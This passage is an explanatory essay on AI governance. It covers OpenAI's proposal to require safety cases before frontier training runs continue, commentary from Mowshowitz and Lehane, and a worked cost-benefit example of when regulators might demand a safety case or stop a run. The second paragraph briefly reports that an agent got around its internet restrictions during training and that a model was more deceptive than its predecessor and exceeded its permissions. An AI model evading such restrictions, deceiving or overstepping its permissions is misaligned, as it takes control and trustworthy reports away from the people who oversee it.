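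Some developers now accept part of the burden. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's proposal goes further than that definition by applying during training, before anyone decides whether to deploy the system.

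According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI had recently paused training after an agent got around its internet restrictions, and had cancelled the release of a model that was more deceptive than its predecessor and exceeded its permissions. Mowshowitz didn't know whether the proposed safety cases would be enough, but thought they would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully carried them out.

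OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability. A company that judges its own safety case can also decide how much evidence is enough. Earlier that month, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety requirements based on what systems can do. A legal requirement would make it harder for a company to lower the standard when a competitor catches up, though large companies can bear the cost of complying more easily than smaller rivals.

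Governments can apply different rules to different measures, because demanding a safety case costs much less than stopping a run. Suppose a run is worth 100 and would cause a loss of 100,000 if it went wrong. If a safety case costs 1 to prepare and removes a tenth of the expected loss, regulators should require one when the probability of disaster is above 0.01%. Cancelling the run costs 100 and removes the whole expected loss, so on its own it is worthwhile only above 0.1%. A regulator who puts the probability at 0.05% should ask for the safety case and let the run continue unless the case reveals a greater danger.
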